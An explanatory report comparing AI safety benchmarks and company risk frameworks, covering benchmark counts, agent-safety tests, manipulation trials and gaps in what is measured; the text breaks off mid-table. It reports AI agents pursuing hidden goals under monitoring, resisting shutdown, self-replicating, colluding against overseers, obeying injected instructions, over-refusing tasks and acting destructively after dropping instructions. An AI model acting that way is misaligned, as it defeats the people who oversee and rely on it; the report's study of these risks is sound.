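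The zeros apply only to six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and say they chose these six to study what companies commonly report. But their choice also affected the result. Their list of 23 includes biology tests that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The CBRN count might have been higher if they had included those tests in the final six.

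### Sorting 210 benchmarks by what people already know

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) counted each benchmark once in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, so BBQ, with 58,492 questions, counts the same as a benchmark with 50. They searched conference papers and preprints for benchmarks that aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and resistance to attacks. After 160 benchmarks, new batches stopped revealing new patterns in how researchers design such tests, and the team continued to 210 to make sure. The collection is broad but not exhaustive.

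Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk management tool that groups risks by people's awareness and understanding of them.

| Group | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented failures that people already monitor | Fixed prompts that test for toxic answers | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | Expected risks whose exact form is unclear | Automated searches for new ways round safeguards | 33 (16%) |
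| Unknown knowns | Problems understood in other fields but overlooked in safety testing | Failure on data unlike the training data | 5 (2%) |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour nobody foresaw | Games between AI agents that reveal unexpected behaviour | 2 (1%) |

A count by subject can't show whether benchmarks test only for failures that somebody had already described, which might be true even if a company's tests match its list of risks perfectly. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks clearly state which risks they leave out, so readers of the other 138 have to work out what a good score doesn't cover.

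The matrix can't show whether benchmarks cover cyberattacks better than manipulation, because it groups fixed questions on hacking with fixed questions on racial bias as known knowns. An analyst would have to sort the 210 benchmarks again by subject before adding them to a crosswalk.

The small number of benchmarks for unknown unknowns is also weaker evidence of researchers' priorities than it seems. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, which is difficult to write for behaviour nobody has imagined. Once an exploratory test finds a new failure and other researchers build a benchmark for it, that benchmark covers a known risk. Open-ended red-teaming may be a better way to look for surprises, but it often produces no benchmark to count.

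Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as indicative. One author coded each benchmark and a second reviewed the result, which catches careless errors but isn't independent coding. Moving a few benchmarks between groups wouldn't change the finding that known risks dominate, but it could easily double or halve the count for a group with only two benchmarks.

### Forty benchmarks for AI agents

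Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) did sort a narrower group of tests by subject in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. An AI agent is a model that can act, for instance by sending emails or running code. The researchers found 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test whether agents behave safely. They checked each benchmark for ten risks and recorded whether each risk was its main purpose, a secondary subject or absent.

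| Risk | Benchmarks with this as a main purpose | Limits of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | None tests failures that spread from agent to agent |
| Memory | 7 | Nearly all test deliberate attacks |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 | All use isolated test environments |
| Privacy | 6 | All test privacy alongside another risk |
| Hidden instructions in web pages, emails and other data | 5 | Most check only for a particular forbidden action |
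| Mistakes in using tools | 5 | Most allow a limited set of tools |
| Direct misuse | 4 | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation share one row |
| Pursuing goals in unintended ways | 4 | Most rely on pressure from incentives or task design |
| Effects on the surroundings | 3 | Nearly all concern robots in homes |
| Robustness | 0 | Seven benchmarks cover it as a secondary subject |

The numbers add up to more than 40 because some benchmarks have more than one main purpose.

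Li and colleagues' table shows that public tests of self-replication and evading oversight do exist. The earlier count showed zeros for both because its six benchmarks didn't include these tests. RepliBench has 86 tasks on whether a model can copy itself and persist on other computers. SHADE-Arena, which Anthropic uses, tests whether an agent can pursue a hidden harmful goal while being monitored. Another benchmark includes more than 100,000 trials on whether models resist being shut down. Automated AI research, the third capability missing from the earlier count, has no row of its own in the table.

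By contrast, laws and policy documents rarely mention the risk from interacting agents, yet more agent benchmarks focus on it than on any other risk. But Li and colleagues warn that such counts overstate how deep the testing goes. All nine benchmarks run in isolated test environments with limited tools. Six don't measure whether the agents remain useful, so an agent that refuses every task could look very safe on them.

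The tests of memory have a similar weakness. Six of the seven are devoted to memory, and all six test attacks, such as planting false information in an agent's records. None tests what happens when an agent shortens its own history to save space and drops an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything". This can happen without an attacker, and Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents took destructive actions afterwards.

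The table doesn't fit the European code's four risks very well. CBRN, cyber operations and disinformation all come under direct misuse, so the four benchmarks in that row could in principle all be about fraud. Some relevant tests are in other rows, where someone looking for weapons tests only under misuse would miss them. For example, PropensityBench covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical security, but it's listed under autonomy because it measures what a model tends to do when given dangerous tools.

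One author made the initial judgements, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1 per cent of the cells in a larger table that included five related projects. Li and colleagues rightly caution that this isn't evidence of independent agreement, because the models were shown the existing answers.

#### Two benchmarks for the same risk

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the tests ranked them similarly. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). It was 0.10, about what chance would produce.

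Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, because the benchmarks measure different risks. A model that refuses criminals' requests might still obey instructions hidden in an email. Also, ten of the twelve models scored zero on one of the four tests. That test can't contribute much to any ranking, so the low W is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks.

Two benchmarks of the same risk, hidden instructions, produced the more worrying result. Attacks succeeded every time on AgentDojo against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but never on InjecAgent against either model. A crosswalk would count both benchmarks as coverage in the same row, yet a company that reported only one could appear either completely vulnerable or completely safe.

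### Why more questions can add little

A large benchmark can precisely measure a model's failure rate on the topic it covers. If a model fails half the time and the questions are independent, the standard error of its measured failure rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), where *n* is the number of questions. This is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.5 points with 10,000. If the questions are about trivia, this tenfold gain in precision doesn't make the estimate better evidence about manipulation.

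A question's value also depends on how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by the share of real queries on that subject. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 80.6 per cent of those about sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, these subjects accounted for 0.05 per cent and 5.93 per cent of queries:

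- Self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001, or about one query in 90,000.
- Sexual content: 0.194 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115, or about one query in 87.

(These figures follow the paper's appendix. A table in the main text swaps the refusal rates for sexual content and violence.)

The failure rates differ by a factor of nine, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about a thousand. That gap doesn't make sexual content the more serious problem, since one bad answer about suicide could lead to a death. Counting every question equally leaves out both frequency and severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

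Most of the benchmarks, 143 of the 210, also test only a single question and answer. Manipulation often takes longer, because a persuader has to learn what someone believes and respond to their objections. One trial that measures people's beliefs before and after a long conversation could therefore be more informative than all 642 questions labelled manipulation, none of which involves a person who might change their mind.

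Such trials are scarcest for the most serious risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive, and limited by legal and ethical constraints. The report adds that evaluations usually test one AI tool at a time, although a real attacker might use several, and that it is unclear whether the evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. Adding thousands of biology exam questions would raise the count but would not resolve that uncertainty.

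### What public counts leave out

Counts of public benchmarks also miss companies' private tests. Companies have the strongest reasons to keep secret their tests of whether a model could help someone build weapons, so we should expect few public benchmarks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks even if companies test for them thoroughly.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, shows how much a count could miss. It lists six tests of chemical and biological knowledge in three groups:

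- Two are public: part of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry questions in WMDP.
- Two are private tests of knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, one on virology and one on molecular biology.
- Two are private tests of work that relates directly to harmful biological agents, or to deliberate stand-ins for them.

A count of public benchmarks would include a third of these tests and omit the two closest to the danger. According to the report, even the full set of evaluations doesn't cover every ability that could help a real attacker, so adding the private tests would improve the count without making it complete.

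Prandi and colleagues anticipated this objection. They know companies use confidential evaluations from outside organisations, and reply that the absence of these tests from the public record supports their point about accountability. That is fair. But they also suggest that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities, and a count of public questions can't show that.

### What a count can support

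Counts are most useful for judging a particular body of evidence. If a company gave a regulator only its scores on the six benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP, the regulator could reasonably object that those benchmarks contain almost nothing about loss of control. The objection would hold even if the company had excellent private tests, because it applies only to the evidence the company submitted. It would not show that nobody tests for loss of control, since RepliBench tests part of it.

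A zero is usually more informative than a high percentage. An analyst can search for a test of the missing category, and finding one good test elsewhere can show that the gap is limited to the collection. A figure such as 88 per cent takes more work to interpret, because the analyst has to check what kinds of questions the category contains. Repeating a count a year later can also show whether testing has shifted, if the labels, the labelling model and the rules for choosing benchmarks stay the same.

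Counting benchmarks by subject can also help with planning cheap first checks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) for the European Commission's research centre, describes safety benchmarks for the code's four risks as still in development. It recommends keeping the more rigorous and costly evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or will operate in high-risk fields. A count can show which subjects have no public benchmark for the first checks, but someone still has to test whether the existing benchmarks can identify the models that need closer examination.

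A crosswalk works better if it names the most informative test for each risk and puts the count in a note, with its date and unit. For manipulation, the main entry could be Google DeepMind's trials with people, with a note that in August 2025 six common benchmarks had 642 questions labeled as manipulation.

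## Telling real gaps from apparent ones

A cell in a crosswalk may be blank because the company uses another name for the risk, handles it in another document, or left it out on purpose. Someone outside the company may have measured the risk anyway. An analyst has to rule out all of these possibilities before saying that nobody measures it.

### Five questions about a blank cell

1. Does the company list the risk under another name? The definitions decide this, since headings can mislead.
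2. Does the company deal with it in another document, such as a usage policy, a legal framework or a system card?
3. Has the company given a reason for leaving it out, and does the reason fit this risk?
4. Has anyone outside the companies measured it?
5. If the answer is no so far, where did the analyst look, and when?

The first three questions are about lists, and the last two are about measurement. A yes to any of the first three explains the blank cell but doesn't show that anyone has tested for the risk, so the analyst should always go on to the fourth. For instance, OpenAI names nuclear weapons in two documents, but neither has a threshold for them.

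The fourth question takes the most work, because researchers in other fields use different terms. A psychologist studying people who depend emotionally on chatbots may write about "attachment" or "problematic use" and never mention AI safety. A search for the risk names used in company frameworks would miss that research.

If the search finds nothing, the analyst can claim a measurement gap only within the sources searched. Beyond those sources, the verdict is "open". Several verdicts below are open because they rest mainly on company documents and surveys of AI benchmarks, which wouldn't reveal a study in a medical or education journal.

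### Why companies leave risks out

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of the criteria in its Preparedness Framework. The table applies these criteria to two subjects that OpenAI stopped tracking in April 2025. OpenAI hasn't published a judgement on each criterion, so the last two columns are an outside interpretation.

| Criterion | What it requires | Persuasion | Nuclear weapons |
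|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the model to severe harm | Arguable | Yes |
| Measurable | Evaluations, existing or possible, that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly: researchers can measure persuasion, but not its worst effects | Not fully outside classified settings |
| Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only by an indirect route | Yes |
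| Net new | Impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that actor with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Arguable | Unclear, since the physical barriers remain |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Usually slow, though an election is hard to rerun | Yes |

OpenAI says it dropped persuasion mainly because the framework covers only harms that meet its definition of severe, and persuasion risks don't fit the criteria. It adds that many of these risks need solutions from society as a whole. It doesn't say that persuasion is impossible to measure.

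Under the fourth criterion, even an old kind of harm can count as new if AI makes it much cheaper or makes it possible for people who couldn't have done it before. Patiently persuading a million voters one-to-one might qualify, since no campaign could afford to hire that many canvassers.

Anthropic gives a general reason instead. It writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that catastrophic risks aren't the only ones it considers important, and that it wants the policy to stay focused on those it prioritises most. It has used the same wording since version 3.0.

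That makes the third question harder to answer for Anthropic than for OpenAI. The policy has no thresholds for emotional dependence or nuclear weapons, and the same general statement covers both, although one mostly harms people individually and the other could kill millions. An analyst can record "outside the stated scope" but has no reasoning about the particular risk to check. The forum essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out a similar limit in Anthropic's August risk report, which focuses on three catastrophic threat models and leaves out subjects such as misleading hallucinations and mass job losses.

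### When nobody knows how to measure a risk

OpenAI's second criterion could keep a serious danger off the tracked list only because the danger is poorly understood. The less researchers know about a threat, the harder it is to design a test for it. If the threat isn't on the list, the company also has less reason to pay for the research that would make it measurable.

OpenAI promises to develop threat models for its research categories, work on better measurements, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, receives periodic reviews and decides whether to recommend changes.

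This works to some extent for nuclear weapons. Secrecy prevents full testing, so a strict reading of the second criterion might have removed the subject from the framework altogether. But it stays on the second list, and the planned response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

Autonomous replication is a less encouraging case. OpenAI says it will respond by making it a tracked category, but lists no particular safeguard for the meantime. More than a year and a half later, OpenAI has not published a version of the framework that moves any of the five research categories into the tracked group, although its legal framework has exploratory tiers for parts of some. In August 2026, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the current framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security. It didn't mention changing how it chooses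 which risks to track.

A bigger problem is that every research category is something a model can do or tends to do, while some dangers come from how a whole society uses harmless abilities. If millions of people gradually stop making decisions for themselves, the cause may be an ordinary model that gives good advice, with no dangerous ability to put on the list. The research categories therefore help with abilities that are hard to test, but do little about this kind of danger.

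The effect of uncertainty also depends on whether a risk has a threshold. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, so a poor test can lead to more caution. For a risk with no threshold, a poor test mostly leads to more research, and the model's release still goes ahead.

Anthropic shows that a company can set a threshold before it knows how to test for it. It admits that it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed its thresholds, and relies on written arguments about safety instead. This allowed it to include misaligned AI systems, which OpenAI covers mostly through research categories. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell in advance what result would count. I think the approach is still worthwhile for the few dangers that would be both severe and hard to reverse, but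 a company that used it for every poorly understood risk would end up with a list of thresholds that nobody could apply.

### Harmful manipulation

Manipulation easily passes the first three questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both list it in their legal documents, Google DeepMind has a threshold for it, and OpenAI has explained why its voluntary framework leaves it out. It is harder to judge how informative the measurements are.

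Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's trials in full in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investing and health supplements. Two thirds of the participants talked to the model for at least five exchanges, while the rest read a set of cards. The cards were also one-sided, so the trials compared a persuasive chatbot with persuasive reading. The effects might have been larger if the comparison group had received no information.

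Participants could then act on their views. In the policy studies, they could agree to sign a petition or give part of a $3 bonus (£3 or ₹180 outside the US) to a campaigning non-profit. The researchers had invented the non-profit and told participants so afterwards.

The results varied by subject. On public policy, the model changed more minds than the cards did and persuaded more people to agree to sign, but it didn't significantly increase donations. On investing, it also got more people to stake their own bonus. On health, it had no significant effect on either action, and one version of the model was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already held.

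The researchers also tested whether manipulative tactics work. They told one version of the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave the other a hidden goal but did not tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded.

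Software can easily count appeals to fear in a transcript, but Akbulut and colleagues found that the count doesn't consistently predict whether the person changes their mind. The 8.8 per cent is also an imperfect measure of propensity. The researchers didn't tell that version to manipulate, but they gave it a hidden goal and a person to persuade, which most conversations with a chatbot don't involve.

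Several other limits affect how far the results apply:

- The measure of success includes honest persuasion. According to Akbulut and colleagues, earlier work found that rich factual content persuades people more than personal tailoring or a larger model does. That earlier work includes *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). A model that wins people over with good evidence scores well on this measure without manipulating anyone.
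- Results from one country may not hold in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference.
- The researchers couldn't ethically cause serious harm, so the trials can't show the severe outcomes that Google DeepMind's threshold describes.

#### Persuasion outside the laboratory

In nearly all such studies, researchers pay people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot that tries to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

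One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
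|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point change in support is well within the margin of error.

The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60 per cent. Even so, people whose chatbot argued for the policy averaged three such conversations in eight weeks, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged fewer than two.

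Low exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. If the hidden arguments affected only the 60 per cent who saw the subject mentioned, the average effect on those people was about 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably less persuasive than a focused argument.

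The comparison favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In a side experiment, they asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, a fall of 40 per cent. If the basic income effect faded as quickly, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, still more than six times the effect of the hidden campaign.

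Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into political arguments. Their reasoning is convincing for the case they tested, a company that secretly steers its own customers on one policy. It applies less to the consultant with a voter list from the start of this comparison, who contacts people himself and can open with the subject he wants. It also has little bearing on lonely or frightened users, who might start the dangerous conversation themselves.

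*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour as well as attitudes in large experiments and found sizeable effects on political behaviour. Researchers had again arranged the conversations, so the experiments don't show how often such conversations would happen in ordinary life.

Manipulation is therefore only an apparent gap in the industry's testing, because outsiders have measured it. The field experiment answers a question that Anthropic's simulated campaign couldn't. The gap is partly real at OpenAI, because none of these numbers come from its models. Velez and colleagues used models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and Akbulut and colleagues used one from Google. The best remaining test would be a field trial of a campaign that contacts strangers, though it would be hard to run ethically.

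### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all list these weapons in at least one document, so the open question is whether anyone tests for them.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and its one relevant test checks how well they do so. This test measures a safeguard. A model could refuse nearly every such question and still know enough to help somebody who got around the refusals, so an analyst should record the test under safeguards and keep the capability cell separate.

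Because of the secrecy around nuclear weapons, the most relevant tests may exist only inside governments, so a search of public sources can't settle whether the gap is real. If a government institute has run such tests, even a statement that it did so and told the company the result would be useful.

Radiological weapons look more like a gap that a company could close. OpenAI's description of the research category sets a lower bar for them than for nuclear weapons. The model need only enable someone to create a radiological threat, whereas for nuclear weapons it must help while the work stays undetected. But OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe and gives them priority in its research. This makes sense if the two compete for the same experts, though it gives lower priority to the risk that is probably easier to study.

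### Failures among many agents

Suppose several retailers each use an AI agent to set prices. Each agent behaves well in its own tests, but together they learn that no one gains from cutting prices first, and customers pay more. No single company's system card would reveal this, because the failure comes from how the agents interact.

The frameworks have no threshold for failures of this kind, though OpenAI's research category on undermining safeguards includes one special case, in which a model colludes against the developer with the models meant to oversee it. The category doesn't cover the retailers' agents, because they haven't undermined anybody's safeguards.

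People outside the companies measure this risk only in part. They test interactions between agents, but none of the nine benchmarks that Li and colleagues found on the subject tests how one agent's failure spreads to others. Model tests could close much of the remaining gap if they put agents from several developers into the same simulated market or office. It is less clear who should pay for these tests, since each company's framework covers only its own models.

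### Concentration of power and gradual loss of influence

These two dangers can look alike at first. In the first, a few people use AI to gain control over everyone else. In the second, people and institutions hand over so many decisions that they can no longer easily take them back, even though nobody has seized control.

Anthropic partly covers concentration of power under its threshold for automated research, where it mentions rapid disruptions to the global balance of power, and it does so more fully than that heading suggests. It recommends that any developer at this threshold be able to show that even insiders with the most access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. It says the necessary controls would probably have to restrict staff "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour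 by people as well as models.

The tests attached to the threshold measure how much research a model can do and how fast AI is improving, not a company's power over a government. A company could double its pace of research without gaining any such power, or could gain it by becoming the only supplier of a service the government can't do without. Better research tests wouldn't distinguish these cases.

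The field experiment on hidden persuasion measures one small route to power. Velez and colleagues designed it partly because in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. If a company that controls a popular chatbot could quietly change what its users believe, its owners would have a new kind of political influence. The experiment suggests that this method is weak, at least over eight weeks and on one policy. It did not test other routes, such as control of computing power or of the systems an army relies on. So one company partly lists the danger, and outsiders have measured a small part of it. It is unclear whether economists or political scientists have measured more.

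Gradual loss of influence is harder to find on any company's list of thresholds. OpenAI's loss-of-control category covers models that their developer can't direct or shut down. When influence is lost gradually, people could still shut the model down at any time, but they don't because a hospital or tax office no longer works without it. Anthropic comes closest, since its threshold for misaligned systems applies only to AI that people rely on heavily. But Anthropic treats this reliance as something that makes sabotage more dangerous, rather than as a harm in itself.

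OpenAI's criteria may not exclude this danger for being slow. The fifth criterion accepts harms that are either immediate or impossible to remedy, so a slow but irreversible loss would qualify. Measurability is the bigger obstacle, because no test of a model's abilities closely tracks how much say people still have.

Company leaders care about the subject. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The Next Web reports that they suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A limit on perplexity might slow the growth of AI's abilities, but a model's perplexity doesn't depend on how much people follow its advice.

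Both the frameworks and the tests of models have a gap here. It is unclear whether surveys of workplaces or public bodies already supply some of the missing data.

### Emotional dependence, skills and public knowledge

Emotional dependence is not a real gap, because OpenAI has said its standard safety tests would include emotional reliance. Its Preparedness Framework also links to a company study of how people use ChatGPT for emotional purposes.

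A test of a model measures something different from a study of its users. Testers can write messages from an imaginary lonely user and check whether the model encourages that user to see friends. But to learn whether real users withdraw from their friends, researchers have to follow them for weeks or months, preferably with a comparison group.

The political field experiment shows that such a study is feasible. Velez and colleagues also recorded how people felt about the chatbot, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. Trust isn't the same as dependence, the change is small, and the figures have no comparison group of people who didn't use the chatbot. But the same design, with questions about loneliness and time spent with other people, would give much better evidence than a set of written prompts. OpenAI's gap is only apparent, because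 the company deals with the risk outside its framework. It is unclear how good the evidence is across the industry.

Erosion of skills differs because a model can cause it by performing well. A student who gets perfect answers may learn less than one who struggles, so learning could get worse as models score higher on accuracy tests. The obvious way to measure this is to have some people work with AI and others without it, then test everyone without it. Researchers in education and medicine run such trials, so it is unsafe to claim that nobody measures skill erosion. The three oldest frameworks set no threshold for it, and it would probably not meet OpenAI's criteria for severity and speed.

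Public knowledge needs its own row because the sources everyone depends on could get worse even if each person keeps their skills. For example, websites could fill up with plausible errors that later writers copy. Hallucination tests measure how often a model produces errors, but not how many people publish them or how long the errors survive before someone corrects them. Whether skills and public knowledge are real gaps is still an open question, and answering it means looking outside AI safety research.

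### Military use

Company frameworks cover weapons at length, but mostly the risk of the wrong people getting them. The thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks concern terrorists, criminals or a model acting by itself. They don't cover an army that uses a model, lawfully and with the developer's consent, to choose targets.

A few entries come close to covering this gap. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions weapons development, and its threshold for misaligned systems could cover a model that sabotaged a defence ministry. Neither would cover a model that followed instructions but gave bad advice to a general in a crisis.

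The laws leave out much of the same area. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the European AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These exclusions are explicit, so the third question has an answer, but they are based on who has authority over armies, which is no reason to think the danger is small.

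Anyone with access to a model can run a simulated crisis and record whether the model recommends escalation. The results would be useful evidence about the model but weak evidence about a real headquarters, where officers may overrule the model or be too rushed to check its advice. Armed forces hold the data on actual use and have good reasons to keep it secret. The frameworks have a gap here, but it is unclear whether anyone is measuring the risk.

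### What a test of a model can settle

The missing evidence for each candidate falls partly inside the model and partly outside it.

| Risk | A test of a model could show | Only data about people or institutions could show |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | How persuasive the model is once a conversation starts | How often such conversations happen, and what people do afterwards |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Whether it supplies knowledge an attacker lacks | Who can get the materials and equipment |
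| Many interacting agents | How groups of agents fail in a simulated setting | How often agents from different firms fail together in real use |
| Concentration of power | Whether it would help an insider seize control | Who controls the computing power, and who depends on them |
| Gradual loss of influence | Whether it encourages people to decide for themselves | How many decisions people still check, and could take back |
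| Emotional dependence | How it responds to a user who seems attached to it | Whether users see less of other people over time |
| Skills and public knowledge | Whether it explains its answers, and how often it is wrong | Whether people do worse without it, and how far errors spread |
| Military use | What it recommends in a simulated crisis | Whether commanders follow it, and who checks |

Tests of models could supply most of what is missing for radiological weapons and interacting agents. But even very good tests would not answer the main question about gradual loss of influence, loss of skills, or concentration of power, so a new benchmark for one of these three would fill a cell in the table without closing the gap.

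AI companies can collect some of the outside data themselves. They can see how often people return to a chatbot, what they ask it, and whether a customer's staff edit a model's decisions before acting on them. The best studies would probably combine company records with surveys by independent researchers, because companies can't see what those people do elsewhere. Privacy limits how much of this data anyone should collect.

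### Should frameworks stay narrow?

Companies have a good case for keeping their frameworks short. When OpenAI published the current version of its framework, it said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Crossing a threshold in a framework can stop a release or halt development. If the list included dozens of slow or poorly understood harms, a company would either have to stop constantly or get used to ignoring its thresholds, and it could then start ignoring the ones for biological weapons too.

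The persuasion research gives this argument some unexpected support. If OpenAI had kept a persuasion threshold and set it using the usual survey experiments, a model that moved support for a policy by 21 points in one conversation would have looked alarming. The field experiment found that weeks of hidden persuasion moved support by about 1 point, if at all. The threshold could have delayed a useful model because of an effect that mostly disappears when people choose their own conversations.

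Some remedies are also ones a framework can't provide. For persuasion, OpenAI points to its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where images and other media come from, and to state laws on the same subject. Holding back one model wouldn't serve the same purpose.

But a short framework is only safe if the company's other documents cover what it leaves out, and for several candidate gaps they don't. OpenAI monitors influence operations and prohibits political manipulation, yet it hasn't published a level of persuasive ability, or a number of detected campaigns, at which it would do more. The best evidence that the risk may be smaller than people feared came from the field experiment, which researchers at Columbia and Yale ran with a grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, and not from a company's own safety process. The experiment could as easily have shown the opposite,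 and no company has published rules for what it would have done then.

Critics of narrow frameworks could therefore ask a company to keep its short list and publish a second list of the serious risks it left out, rather than ask for more thresholds. Each entry would say why the risk was left out, which document or team handles it, and what evidence would lead the company to add it to the short list. OpenAI's research categories already do part of this for five capabilities. Covering dangers such as gradual loss of influence would take a page or two, and would let outsiders answer the first three questions without searching all the company's published documents.

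## Using the comparison to decide what to test next

An empty cell alone doesn't justify paying for a test. Some missing tests wouldn't change anybody's mind, and some risks that companies already test need a better test. Medical research has the same problem. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, note that ranking diseases by the harm they do helps funders find neglected areas, but doesn't tell them which studies to run there.

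Minelli and Baio also describe a method, similar to a crosswalk, in which funders look for treatments that doctors use very differently and pay for research on them. This works if doctors disagree because the evidence is weak, but another study won't help if some doctors are ignoring good evidence. Differences between companies' risk lists have the same two explanations. More trials might show how well chatbots persuade people, but they can't settle whether a slow harm belongs in a framework built for emergencies.

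### The value of a test

Minelli and Baio recommend an approach called value of information, which treats a study as worth only what it adds to a later decision. For a single test, the rule is:

net value = (chance that the result changes a decision × loss avoided if it does) − cost of the test

The rule comes from comparing choosing now with choosing after the result arrives. A result adds value only if it changes the choice, so the rule multiplies the probability of such a result by its average benefit.

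The table applies it to two possible tests. All the figures are invented, and money is in millions of dollars.

| Test | Chance of changing a decision | Loss avoided | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more set of biology questions | 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 × 100 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Manipulation trial with people | 0.10 | 30 | 2 | 0.10 × 30 − 2 = 1.0 |

The manipulation trial is worth twice as much as the biology questions, although it costs four times as much and concerns a smaller loss. The biology questions are worth less because they would rarely change a decision. Anthropic, for example, already accepts that its latest models have the abilities described in its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, so another high score would not change its protections.

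*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) derives a similar result for software agents that must decide whether to repair a failing plan or start again. A diagnosis is worth running only if its result could change the agent's choice. Being very uncertain about the result isn't enough. A company may not know whether its model would score 70 or 95 per cent on a biology exam, but if it would apply the same safeguards at both scores, the exam has no value for that decision.

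The loss term should count only the improvement from changing the decision. It's easy to use the cost of the whole disaster instead, which makes almost any test look worthwhile. Suppose a bad test result would mean a 12 per cent chance of an attack costing $1,000 million, and extra safeguards costing $10 million would cut that chance to 1 per cent. In millions of dollars, the loss avoided is then 0.11 × 1,000 − 10 = 100, the figure in the table.

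Delay also counts against a test. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a study of a bladder test, subtracts both the price of further research and the loss from putting off a recommendation while that research runs. AI companies release models so often that a slow test can lose much of its value. The field experiment on hidden persuasion took twelve weeks, while Anthropic published one system card in September and the card for the next version in November. A score for a particular model may be out of date by the time it arrives. Findings about people, such as how rarely they discuss politics with a chatbot, probably last longer.

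### Reporting the uncertainty

Nobody knows the loss from manipulation to within a factor of two. Halving it to 15 makes the trial a waste of money, with a net value of 0.10 × 15 − 2 = −0.5. The ranking then reverses, because the biology questions are still worth 0.5. Anyone who publishes a ranking like this should show how it changes with the least certain estimate.

| Loss avoided by the manipulation trial | Net value of the trial | Better test |
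|---|---|---|
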